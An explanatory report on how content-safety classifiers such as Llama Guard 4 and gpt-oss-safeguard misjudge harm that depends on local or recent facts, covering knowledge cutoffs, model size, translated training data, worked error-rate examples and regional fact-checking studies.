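# Detecting harmful content when the classifier lacks local facts

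## What does it mean for harm to depend on a local fact?

Online platforms and chatbot makers use machine-learning models to screen text and images for harm. For many items, the words are enough to identify the harm: a request for bomb-making instructions is dangerous whoever sends it. For others, the harm depends on a local fact, meaning a checkable fact about a particular place, event, institution or person, which may also change with time. For example, the message "Voting in this district has moved to Thursday" is a public service if the election office has moved the vote, but voter suppression if it has not.

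Two cases from the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 come close to this example. Charles (2026), in *Here We Go Again*, reported on the conservative site Townhall that fake texts about changed polling places had reached voters in Fulton County, Georgia. On the same day Willis (2026), in *FBI scrambles after giving voters blatantly false Election Day info*, reported on the left-leaning site Raw Story that the FBI's New Haven field office had told its followers on X that Election Day was Wednesday, when it was Tuesday. The post stayed up for hours, although X users had quickly spotted the error. Because the post came from a real government office, a filter that trusted official accounts would have passed it, and catching the error required knowing the election date.

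Platforms have rules for such messages. Meta (2022) listed misinformation about the dates, locations, times and methods of voting among the content it would remove, and Meta's *US 2024 Election Fact Sheet 2* states much the same policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Applying such a rule requires knowing when, where and how the vote actually happens.

### What a safeguard model takes in and puts out

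A safeguard model labels a prompt, reply or post as safe or harmful, usually by category. Engineers also call it a guard model or a guardrail. Most current ones are language models trained further for this one task.

Meta's Llama Guard family is a well-documented example. According to Meta's developer guide, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 takes one long prompt containing an instruction to check for unsafe content, a list of harm categories, the conversation, and a request to assess only the last message. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories, such as S13 for elections. Developers can rewrite the category descriptions to suit their product.

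Behind the word there is a number. For Llama Guard 3, Meta takes the probability that the model's first output word is "unsafe" as a score, and a developer can then choose the threshold above which an item counts as harmful. Shieldstral, a smaller model that the French company Mistral AI released in August 2026, works on the same principle with a different form of input. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe an input of three fields: an instruction that sets how strict to be, a yes/no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the content itself. The model gives a raw value z to each of the two possible answers, and the score is

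s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

which runs from 0 to 1. At the standard setting, a score above 0.5 counts as a violation.

Other designs return more than a score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take a policy written by the developer and the content to be judged, then return a verdict and the reasoning behind it. An older type of classifier never receives the policy and has to infer what it prohibits from thousands of labelled examples.

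A safeguard model can check the user's prompt before a chatbot answers, the answer before the user reads it, or both. Meta compares the two checks in its model card for Llama Guard 4, a document that describes the model and its limits (NVIDIA hosts a copy). Checking prompts stops trouble early, while checking answers gives the chatbot a chance to respond safely to a risky prompt. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts reduced violations more but also led to more refusals.

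The other place to run a classifier is on a platform's posts and messages. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters that reads a platform's policy and scores a message against several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat, game lobbies and direct messages. Speed matters because the volume is large. OpenAI concedes that its reasoning models are hard to run on all of a platform's content, and internally it uses smaller, faster classifiers to pick out what deserves a closer look.

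In all these designs, the model receives the item, a rule or a list of categories, and perhaps the rest of the conversation. It receives the election calendar only if a developer includes it. The model may have learned the date in training, but its training data may contain little about the district or end before the change.

### The warning in the Llama Guard documentation

Meta has acknowledged this gap since 2024. Llama Guard 2 covers 11 of the 13 harm categories in a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons, according to its model card (copied on Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* page). Meta left out elections and defamation because, it said, moderating them requires up-to-date factual sources and a way to check whether a statement is true. For these two categories, it recommended using other tools alongside the model, such as retrieval, which means finding documents,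 records or labelled examples and giving them to the model with the item to be judged.

Meta included both categories in the next version and attached a caution. In NVIDIA's copy of the Llama Guard 4 card, it reads "Some hazard categories may require factual, up-to-date knowledge to be evaluated fully". Meta gives defamation, intellectual property and elections as examples. The same sentence appears in a fuller copy of the card, Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, and, without the word "fully", in the card for the previous version, Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*. Meta recommends "more complex systems" for uses that are highly sensitive to these hazards and calls the model a good baseline for generic uses. The developer guide with the prompt template does not repeat the caution.

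The caution is there because some categories are defined by facts that the text alone cannot settle. Elections covers replies with "factually incorrect information" about the time, place or manner of voting. Defamation covers replies that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Whether a text infringes intellectual property depends on who owns what. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a competing safeguard model, similarly defines misinformation as demonstrably false claims presented as fact, including election misinformation.

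To cover the new categories in Llama Guard 3, Meta collected more training data, written by people and generated by models. The model card doesn't describe the classifier looking anything up before it gives a verdict. Training examples can teach a model what false claims about voting tend to look like. This helps with a message telling only one party's supporters to vote a day later, which is almost certainly false, but not with a message whose true and false versions look the same.

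Meta's three categories are examples, not a full list. Its caution does not mention non-violent crimes, the category that includes fraud, but whether a text message with a link to "your bank" is fraud or ordinary service depends on who owns the web address.

### Four things a classifier may lack

A safeguard model may misjudge an item from an unfamiliar place because it lacks a local fact, the language, the local norm or the platform's rule. Writers often call all of these "context", even though each needs a different fix.

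Gaps in language are the easiest to measure. In Meta's own tests of Llama Guard 4 on chatbot replies, the model caught 69% of the harmful items in English and 43% on average across French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The model also flagged fewer harmless items in the other languages (3% against 11% in English), so some of the difference may arise because it flags less content of any kind outside English, not because it understands less. A good translation should close whatever part of the gap is due to language, but it would not supply a missing local fact such as the date of a vote.

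A local norm is a community's shared view of what is acceptable. An advertisement that shows a family drinking beer at a picnic would seem unremarkable to most people in Germany and offensive to many in Saudi Arabia. Viewers in the two countries can agree on every fact about the picture and still disagree about whether it does harm. Learning the norm requires asking people what they object to, and even people in the same town may give different answers.

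Each platform decides its own rules. OpenAI gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating in the game. No general list of harms includes that category, and a model that allows those posts has made no factual mistake. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives two similar examples: a model with a fixed definition of harm might flag a heated debate that breaks no rule of the site, and might miss the deletion of citations because nothing in it sounds violent. *CourtGuard* addresses this by retrieving the written policy and giving it to the model. This method was 90% accurate on these rules without further training, compared with 86% for a general model of the kind that OpenAI's safeguard models build on.

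In test results, a missing rule can look much like a missing fact. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports tests of several Llama Guard versions on requests to write misinformation. The third version flagged far more of them than its predecessors, mainly because Meta had added the defamation label. Many misleading prompts still fell outside every category, including one about a broad economic trend that concerned no particular person or election. A model could have the facts needed to recognize that the economic claim was false and still have no label for it. Differences in categories also explain disagreement between models. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two safeguard models, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, reached 0.604 with each other, but Llama Guard reached only 0.340 with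 MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard. The paper attributes the lower agreement to Llama Guard's categories, which put heavy weight on privacy and intellectual property. These results don't show which model has more accurate factual knowledge.

Without the local fact, a classifier with perfect English, a full understanding of local manners and Meta's entire rulebook would still have no basis for judging the voting message. One line from the county's election office would settle the matter, and someone with no interest in the community's values could look it up.

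Real cases often depend on both a special rule and a local fact. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, the user celmore25 gave the model a custom rule against discussing competitors of the bank JP Morgan, then a conversation in which a customer asks about savings accounts at Goldman Sachs. The model classified the conversation as "safe". To reach the intended verdict, it needed the rule, which no standard taxonomy contains, and the fact that Goldman Sachs competes with JP Morgan. A member of Meta's Llama team replied that the original prompt had produced an "unsafe" score of 0.020. A longer version of the rule, which banned even mentioning competitors and named Goldman Sachs as one, produced 0.148. A note at the end of the conversation, stating that Goldman Sachs is a competitor and that the conversation therefore engages with one, produced 0.202.

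That is a tenfold rise, but the score is still well below 0.5, the threshold Meta used when it evaluated the model. The longer rule added both the fact and a stricter standard, so the figures do not show how much each contributed. The final note also nearly dictated the answer. The Meta employee attributed the result to the model generalising poorly to categories far from ordinary content moderation. One forum exchange is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model given the missing fact may still fail to apply the rule to it.

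### The limit on what the text alone can decide

Let x be the text of an item, such as the voting message, and let p(x) be the share of items with that text that are harmful. A classifier that receives only x has to treat all these items alike. Its error rate is 1 − p(x) if it flags them all, since it is wrong about the harmless ones, and p(x) if it passes them all, since it is wrong about the harmful ones. The lower of these two rates is min(p(x), 1 − p(x)). Flagging a fraction q of the items at random does not improve on this, because the resulting error rate, q(1 − p(x)) + (1 − q)p(x), lies between the other two.

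Averaged over all texts, each weighted by how often it occurs, this gives a floor:

error ≥ average of min(p(x), 1 − p(x)).

Statisticians call the right-hand side the Bayes error. It does not depend on the size of the classifier. A larger model with more training data may estimate p(x) better and so get closer to the Bayes error, but it cannot go below it, because that would require giving different answers to identical inputs and being right each time.

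Here x is everything the classifier receives, including a timestamp or the sender's location if the developer supplies them. A message about "this district" may be true in one county and false in the next, so even a classifier that had memorized every election calendar in the country couldn't tell whether it was true without some indication of which district is meant. If a message instead names Fulton County and the date of the election, all copies of it are true or all are false, so p(x) is 0 or 1 and the floor is zero. A classifier may still get that message wrong because it doesn't know the fact, but a model that had learned the fact in training could answer correctly.

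Suppose that 1,000 copies of the vague message circulate in different districts and that 300 of them are false. If a classifier has only the text, its best policy is to pass them all, which makes it wrong on 300 messages, or 30%.

With a lookup added, the system identifies the district and searches for the official voting date. If it finds the right record for 80% of the messages and nothing for the rest, it makes no errors on the 800 messages with a record. Of the 200 without one, 30% are false, and the system still passes them, so it makes 60 errors. The overall error rate falls from 30% to 6%.

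Records go out of date, however. Suppose the system finds the right record for 75% of the messages, a stale and wrong one for 5%, and none for 20%. If it follows every record it finds, it is wrong on all 50 messages with a stale record. Together with the 60 errors from before, that makes 110, which raises the error rate from 6% to 11%.

More generally, if s is the share of messages with a stale record and m the share with none, the error rate in this example is s + 0.3m. A stale record adds more than three times as much error as a missing one, because it always produces a wrong answer, while the guess the system falls back on when a record is missing is wrong only 30% of the time. If m is 20%, the lookup is worse than no lookup once s exceeds 24%.

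These figures depend on messages without a record being false as often as the others, 30% of the time. There are good reasons to doubt this. A genuine last-minute change may be too recent to appear in any record, which would make the unmatched messages true more often. An invented polling place has no record either, which would make them false more often. If 100 of the 200 unmatched messages were false, the error would be 10% instead of 6%, whether the system passed or flagged them all. If 150 were false, passing them all would misclassify 15% of all messages, while flagging them all would misclassify only 5%.

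The floor applies to systems that must classify every item. A system that may pass an item to someone who knows the district can do better, but this takes up that person's time.

### False positives, false negatives and the usual scores

The error rate combines two kinds of mistake. A false positive is harmless content that the system flags as harmful. Ponak and colleagues describe an early example from 1996, when residents of the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for the internet provider AOL because a profanity filter matched four letters in the town's name. A false negative is harmful content that the system lets through. In the voting example, all 300 errors made without a lookup are false negatives.

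The two mistakes are seldom equally bad. Suppose an election authority considers a missed false message four times as bad as a blocked true one. It should then flag any text for which p(x) is above 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The voting message is at 0.3, so the best policy by this weighting is to block all 1,000 copies, including 700 accurate notices to voters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) treats the design of safeguard models in general as a trade-off of this kind, in which catching more harm must not make legitimate uses impossible. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so reducing both requires more information.

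Researchers usually report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of harmful items that the system catches. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. F1 depends on the threshold for flagging an item, while AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. AUPRC is 1 for a model that scores every harmful item above every harmless one. For a model whose scores carry no information, AUPRC is about equal to the share of harmful items in the test.

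The voting example gives the following figures, on the further assumption that stale records, like missing ones, are unrelated to harm.

| Policy for 1,000 messages, 300 of them false | False negatives | False positives | Error | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, pass everything | 300 | 0 | 30% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Text only, flag everything | 0 | 700 | 70% | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Lookup: 80% right record, 20% none | 60 | 0 | 6% | 0.89 | 0.94 |
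| Lookup: 75% right, 5% stale, 20% none | 75 | 35 | 11% | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Passing everything has a much lower error rate than the other text-only policy, but it also has a lower F1, because F1 doesn't count harmless items that are correctly left alone. The two policies have the same AUPRC, which is fair, since neither can tell a true message from a false one.

Published scores therefore need careful interpretation. On Meta's internal English test, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.939, an AUPRC of 0.985 and a false positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged) of 4%. On the later test that Meta used for Llama Guard 4, the new model's English F1 was 0.61, which Meta reported as 8 points higher than Llama Guard 3's. That puts Llama Guard 3 at about 0.53 on the later test, which gave every harm category equal weight, although the model itself had not changed. The labels can also be unreliable.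 *GLiGuard* attributes a substantial share of its model's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably incorrect benchmark labels, and a person who labels the voting message without checking the date is guessing, as the classifier is.

Averages also hide how well a model does in the categories that depend on facts. Llama Guard 2 missed 4% of the harmful items on violent crimes but 28% of those on self-harm, according to Meta's breakdown, which had no elections category. Llama Guard 4 has one, but Meta reports only its average over all 13 categories. A model that caught 75% of the harmful items in the other twelve categories and no false claims about voting would average 69%, the figure Meta reports for English.

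## Why do safeguard models lack local and recent facts?

A safeguard model gets almost all of its stored knowledge, meaning what it can recall without looking anything up, from the general language model that its developers start with. This base model picked up facts during pretraining, when it learned to predict text from a very large collection. The developers then train it further on examples labelled safe or harmful, which changes how the model uses its knowledge far more than it changes the knowledge itself.

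### The base model's cutoff

Every base model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Meta made Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, whose pretraining data ends in August 2024 according to the model card that NVIDIA hosts. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* describes how Meta cut Scout down to a smaller network and trained the result on safety examples without additional pretraining. When Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, its knowledge was already eight months out of date.

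Some developers alter the base even less. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) presents a safeguard model that NVIDIA trained with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves each of the base model's weight matrices W fixed and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the strength of the correction. NVIDIA chose r = 8. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, the correction then has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 adjustable numbers, against about 16.8 million in W. That is enough to teach a labelling task, but it leaves little room for a new stock of facts, and a set of labelled safety examples is a poor source of news in any case.

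Safety training changed factual recall little in OpenAI's tests. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with their base models, all without web access, on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. The larger safeguard model answered 14.2% correctly and its base model 16.8%. The smaller safeguard model answered 7.2% correctly and its base model 6.7%.

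A model's knowledge becomes more outdated the longer the model is in use. Suppose every town elects a mayor every four years, the elections are spread evenly over time, and half of them bring in someone new. A model with correct data on every mayor as of its August 2024 cutoff would have the wrong name for about 8% of towns by April 2025. By December 2026, 28 months after the cutoff, 28/48 of the towns would have voted again, and the model would be wrong about 29% of all towns.

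Some facts rarely change. US federal elections fall on a Tuesday, so a model trained in 2024 had enough information to reject the FBI field office's post that Election Day 2026 was a Wednesday. It lacked the information to judge the texts about changed polling places in Fulton County, because a polling place can move in any week.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

A developer's stated cutoff date is only a rough guide to what a model knows. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined an effective cutoff, which can differ between sources in the training data. They estimated it by testing models on versions of the same source from different dates, and found that it often differed drastically from the stated cutoff. One reason is that a 2024 web crawl also contains many old copies of pages.

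A later test covers the base models of several current safeguard models. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713 about events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week. They excluded scheduled events because a model could answer questions about those without having seen any later news. Each model could reply "I don't know". The language model that drafted the questions also graded the answers from 0 to 2, and its grades closely matched those of two human graders. An algorithm then searched for dates when the average score changed abruptly. It chose the dates that minimized the variation in scores within the periods between them, with a penalty for each additional date.

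OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the base of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, averaged 0.72 on events before September 2023 and 0.19 on events after it. Yet OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states a cutoff of June 2024 (Pęzik and colleagues give it as July). When prompted for its cutoff, the model output September 2021. The drop in scores probably comes before the stated cutoff because people keep writing about an event for years. A collection that ends in June 2024 contains only the first few articles about that spring's events.

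A stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may run a few months past its stated cutoff, and that only the release date is a firm upper limit. The paper names Mistral as a developer that states no cutoff for its models. Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026, so the model's knowledge could end that summer or well before it.

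The table shows how this affects current safeguard models. "Detected" is the last break that Pęzik and colleagues found in the base model's scores, and a blank cell marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Safeguard model | Parameters | Base model | Languages | Stated cutoff of base | Age in December 2026 | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Llama 4 Scout | English and 7 others tested | August 2024 | 28 months | March 2024 |
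| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 117 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 14 tested, in chat only | June 2024 | 30 months | September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 21 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 14 tested, in chat only | June 2024 | 30 months | July 2023 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | Gemma 3 4B | 9 | August 2024 | 28 months | January 2024 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 8 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | December 2023 | 36 months | March 2023 |
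| Shieldstral 1.0 | 3.8 billion | | | | | |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 9 billion | Gemma | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard | | | 119 | | | |

Some of these details are second-hand. The cutoffs for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 come from Pęzik and colleagues' list of developers' statements. The size and base model of Google's ShieldGemma come from *RSafe* (2025), which presents a rival safeguard model. The number of languages given for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes from *Qwen3Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's developer documentation.

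By the detected dates, the knowledge is even older, at 39 months for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model and 45 months for Nemotron Safety Guard. The base model's recall drops sharply after these dates but doesn't end completely, so the true age lies somewhere between the two columns.

### Facts that few documents mention

Even a model with a recent training cutoff can lack local facts, because it can fail to learn a fact that was in its training data. Pretraining adjusts the model slightly with each passage, so the model learns a fact repeated on thousands of pages much better than one that appears on a single council website.

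The classic evidence is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), which predates all the models in the table. For each of many quiz questions, the paper reports how many training documents mentioned the same people, places or things as the question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, and the paper presents evidence that the relationship is causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that the models of the day would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on questions with little support in the training data. Training methods have changed since then, so that estimate is a poor guide to current models, but the relationship gives a clear reason to expect trouble with local facts.

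The news test by Pęzik and colleagues suggests that newer models still have the problem, although it did not count documents. Its questions concern well-covered events, each reported by ten different outlets on average. The questions came from eleven outlets, all British or American, and two British ones, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*, supplied about half. gpt-oss-120b averaged only 0.72 out of 2 on these questions, even for events before its detected cutoff. The test did not measure recall of subjects like a district election in Kenya or a credit union in rural Peru, but far fewer articles cover such subjects, and models probably recall them less well.

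Thin coverage affects old facts as much as new ones. A model may be unable to recall a small bank's web address even if the bank has used it for fifteen years. Moving the training cutoff forward by two years would not help unless many more people wrote about the bank in those years.

### Small models hold fewer facts

Most safeguard models are small because they have to be fast and cheap to run. A filter that checks messages before anyone reads them delays every one, and a busy platform pays for millions of checks. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) advertises that the model runs on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI devotes more computing to safety. It says safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches, but it still relies on the small classifiers described earlier to choose what a larger model reviews in areas such as biology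 and self-harm.

In a chain like this, the larger model's knowledge helps only with the items it receives. Suppose a platform used the same chain to detect false voting notices. If the small model flagged 60% of them and the large model recognised 90% of those, the system would catch 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. A false notice that reads like an ordinary one is the kind of notice the small model would fail to pass on.

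The disadvantage of small size is clearest when comparing two sizes of the same developer's model. In the results of Pęzik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 averaged 1.44 out of 2 on events up to early 2023 with 70 billion parameters, and 0.56 with 8 billion. NVIDIA built Nemotron Safety Guard on the 8-billion-parameter version. Google's Gemma 3 scored 1.11 with 27 billion parameters and 0.36 with 4 billion, although its two averages cover somewhat different periods. The 4-billion-parameter version is the base of Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety.

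However, a larger model is not always proportionally slower. The gpt-oss models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each word passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. The larger model uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters at a time and the smaller uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion, so they differ much less in computation per word than in total size. Yet the larger one answered more than twice as many SimpleQA questions correctly. This suggests that a developer can add room for facts without slowing the model down in proportion. But the larger model needs a processor with 80 GB of memory, and OpenAI spent almost ten times as much computing time training it as it spent on the smaller one, so the extra parameters may not explain all of the improvement.

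Meta instead made Llama Guard 4 by removing parts of Llama 4 Scout. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Scout has one block that processes every word and sixteen that divide the words among them. Meta kept only the block that processes every word. This removed any facts that depended on the other sixteen, so Scout's scores on the news test probably overstate what Llama Guard 4 can recall.

Many models that lack a fact answer anyway instead of declining. On SimpleQA, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model answered 82% of the questions wrongly and the smaller one 90%, and each declined fewer than 4%. Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less likely to decline questions about events after their cutoff. Their figures for Gemma 3 fit this conclusion, since the 4-billion-parameter version declined 13% of such questions and the 27-billion-parameter version declined 46%. But the small Llama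 3.1 declined 81%, nearly as many as the large one, which declined 86%. How developers train a model to respond when it lacks a fact seems to matter at least as much as its size.

Turning a base model into a classifier can remove the option of answering "I don't know". Llama 4 Scout may give that answer, but Llama Guard 4, the classifier built from it, has to output "safe" or "unsafe". Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "Controversial", but that label indicates severity, not missing information.

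### Safety examples written in English

Many of the labelled examples used in safety training were first written in English, so they are less likely to teach a model local facts, or which local facts matter. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, all of the human-written prompts were in English, and NVIDIA used Google Translate to translate them into the other languages. The whole training set has about 86,000 samples, some of them generated by models. For Nemotron Safety Guard, NVIDIA combined English samples, their translations, and text generated by language models. Meta did somewhat better with Llama Guard 4, adding multilingual data written by expert annotators as well as translations.

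A translated prompt describes the same situation as the original. A prompt about mail-in ballots in Ohio is still about Ohio when it is in Thai, so a model that trains on it learns nothing about how people vote in Thailand. NVIDIA's documentation for Nemotron Safety Guard includes a sample request in Hindi for help getting an AK-47 for self-defence, which the model labels unsafe. Anyone who reads Hindi could understand that judgement without knowing about any Indian institutions. Examples like this usefully extend a model's language coverage, but the number of languages covered, whether nine or 119, is a poor measure of how many places the model has facts about.

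Language can nevertheless affect whether a model can use a fact it has stored. MMMLU is a set of professional translations of MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge and reasoning. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b scored 90% on the English exam but 72% in Swahili and 62% in Yoruba. The questions were the same, so the lost points come from language rather than missing facts. The safeguard version scored about the same as its base model, with 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI cautions that these scores come from chat and do not directly measure classification under a policy.

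Translated test data can also hide the problem. If a company tests its model on translations of English examples, the model can do well in Thai without facing a question that requires knowledge of Thailand. NVIDIA drew the test set for Nemotron 3.5 from the same sources as the training set and reports no results by country. It is therefore hard to say how much the English origin of safety data adds to errors about local facts. The evidence for this cause comes from how developers make the data, whereas direct measurements of recall support age and size as causes.

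### ChatGPT and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Hours later, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. The version *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, about 16 months before the raid. The AI search service Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. The AI critic Gary Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

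Marcus took the episode as evidence that language models are inevitably stuck in the period of their training. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, gave a different explanation in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Its article, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), reported that ChatGPT had answered the same question correctly on 5 January by searching the web. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the centre blamed the system that decides when to search. The two explanations are compatible, because old knowledge produced the wrong answer and a search would have corrected it.

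A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud." According to CJR, the system therefore devoted less computing to it. An automated check had treated a question about a real event as suspicious, which may have led Perplexity to answer from stale data.

Stale knowledge can lead a model to reject true claims and accept false ones. On 4 January, a model with a 2024 cutoff would tend to mark a true report of Maduro's capture as false, because it contradicted the training data, and to accept a false post saying that he was still governing from Caracas, because it matched that data. If the model rejected an invented report that US troops had seized a second president the same night, its only basis would be that the report was surprising, which was also its basis for rejecting the true one. Making the model more likely to accept surprising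 news would therefore let both reports through.

The mistake is harder to notice when a question depends on the outdated fact without asking for it directly. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model relied on older, less protective US standards. It did not mention that the European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024, or indicate that its own information might be out of date.

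The comparison with ChatGPT and Perplexity holds only in part, because they are chatbots, not safeguard models. A safeguard model usually has to decide whether a text breaks a rule, not whether the news in it is true. A model with outdated knowledge can safely pass a report of a military raid if none of its categories depends on whether the raid took place. The risk arises in categories where truth matters. For example, Llama Guard 4 could mistake a true report of a politician's recent arrest for defamation, because its knowledge ends before the arrest. The same could happen with Nemotron Safety Guard's "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy" category.

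In those categories, missing facts may be a bigger problem for a safeguard model than they were for ChatGPT. ChatGPT had a search tool and failed to use it, while a classifier that receives only a policy and a text can't search unless a developer adds a search tool. ChatGPT also stated its error in plain words, so Barrett could see what was wrong. Someone whose accurate post is removed because of a one-word label can't tell that the classifier relied on outdated information.

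## How well do models judge false claims from different regions and periods?

Researchers have measured the effect of missing facts mostly by asking general-purpose language models, not safeguard models, to check claims. The results still matter for safeguard models because a classifier that enforces a rule against false voting information also has to judge whether claims are true. Many of the tested models are also larger than a typical safeguard model and probably recall more facts, so a safeguard model working from memory would be unlikely to do better.

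### The same test in six regions

For *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) collected 600 statements, 100 each from Africa, Asia-Pacific, Europe, Latin America, the Middle East and North America. Half were true and half false. The false statements came from the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP, and the true ones from leading news outlets in each region. All date from April 2017 to September 2023.

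The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 to act as professional fact-checkers and reply only "true", "false" or "unclear". In the first condition, the model received only the statement. In the second, it could also request a Wikipedia page by name, or one section of a page, up to 15 times before answering. In the third, it received the article from which the researchers had taken the statement.

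| Condition | Model | Africa | North America | All six regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement alone | GPT-4o | 43% | 75% | 65.0% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 97% | 84.8% |
| | LLaMA 3.3 | 67% | 96% | 82.2% |
| With Wikipedia | GPT-4o | 19% | 52% | 32.8% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 74% | 48.5% |
| | LLaMA 3.3 | 58% | 93% | 80.2% |
| With the source article | GPT-4o | 98% | 100% | 98.7% |
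| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 100% | 98.7% |
| | LLaMA 3.3 | 99% | 100% | 99.0% |

Every model scored lowest on Africa in the first two conditions. With only 100 statements per region, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Chance could therefore explain some of the small differences between other regions, but not the gap of about 30 points between Africa and North America.

Recency does not explain the gap either. The newest statements are from September 2023, and the models' stated cutoffs are October 2023 for GPT-4o, December 2023 for LLaMA 3.3 and April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language problem is also unlikely, because all three models scored at least 97% in every region in the third condition, when they had the article. The most likely remaining cause is that the training data contained less about the African events. AFP may also have picked harder rumours to check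 in Africa than in North America, and the test does not control for that.

The near-perfect scores in the third condition are weak evidence of how well a model can look facts up, because the model was given an article with the answer in it. For a false statement, the article was AFP's own fact-check, which explains that the statement is false. For a true one, it was a news report containing the statement. A system in real use would have to find the right article first, and for a new rumour there may not be one.

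In the Wikipedia condition, models had to search a source that rarely covers rumours. One false statement concerned remarks that Vladimir Putin had supposedly made about rich Africans. GPT-4o asked for sections of Putin's page called "Controversies" and "Racism and xenophobia", neither of which exists, then read the section on his public image and correctly answered "false". An encyclopedia does not list every invented quotation, so a lookup like this often finds nothing that settles the question.

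### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

Coelho and colleagues counted "unclear" as a wrong answer, which makes Wikipedia look much more harmful than it was. Their counts of true, false and unclear replies also allow a calculation that covers only the statements on which a model gave a verdict.

| Model | Condition | Verdicts given, out of 600 | Right | Accuracy on verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
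| GPT-4o | Statement alone | 416 | 390 | 93.8% |
| | With Wikipedia | 204 | 197 | 96.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Statement alone | 551 | 509 | 92.4% |
| | With Wikipedia | 315 | 291 | 92.4% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | Statement alone | 593 | 493 | 83.1% |
| | With Wikipedia | 576 | 481 | 83.5% |

With Wikipedia, GPT-4o made 7 wrong judgements instead of 26, but its score fell because it answered "unclear" 396 times instead of 184. The drop in errors does not mean that Wikipedia made its verdicts more reliable, since GPT-4o may have judged only the easiest third of the statements.

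The regional gap also comes from different kinds of failure in different models. LLaMA 3.3, working from the statement alone, answered "unclear" only 7 times in the whole test, so at least 26 of its 33 failures on African statements were wrong verdicts. It failed on only 14 true statements across all regions, so at least 19 of the 33 were false statements that it did not label false. That is at least 38% of the 50 false statements from Africa, compared with at most 8% of the 50 from North America. By contrast, GPT-4o with Wikipedia gave only 7 wrong verdicts in total, so at least 74 of its 81 failures on African statements were "unclear" answers.

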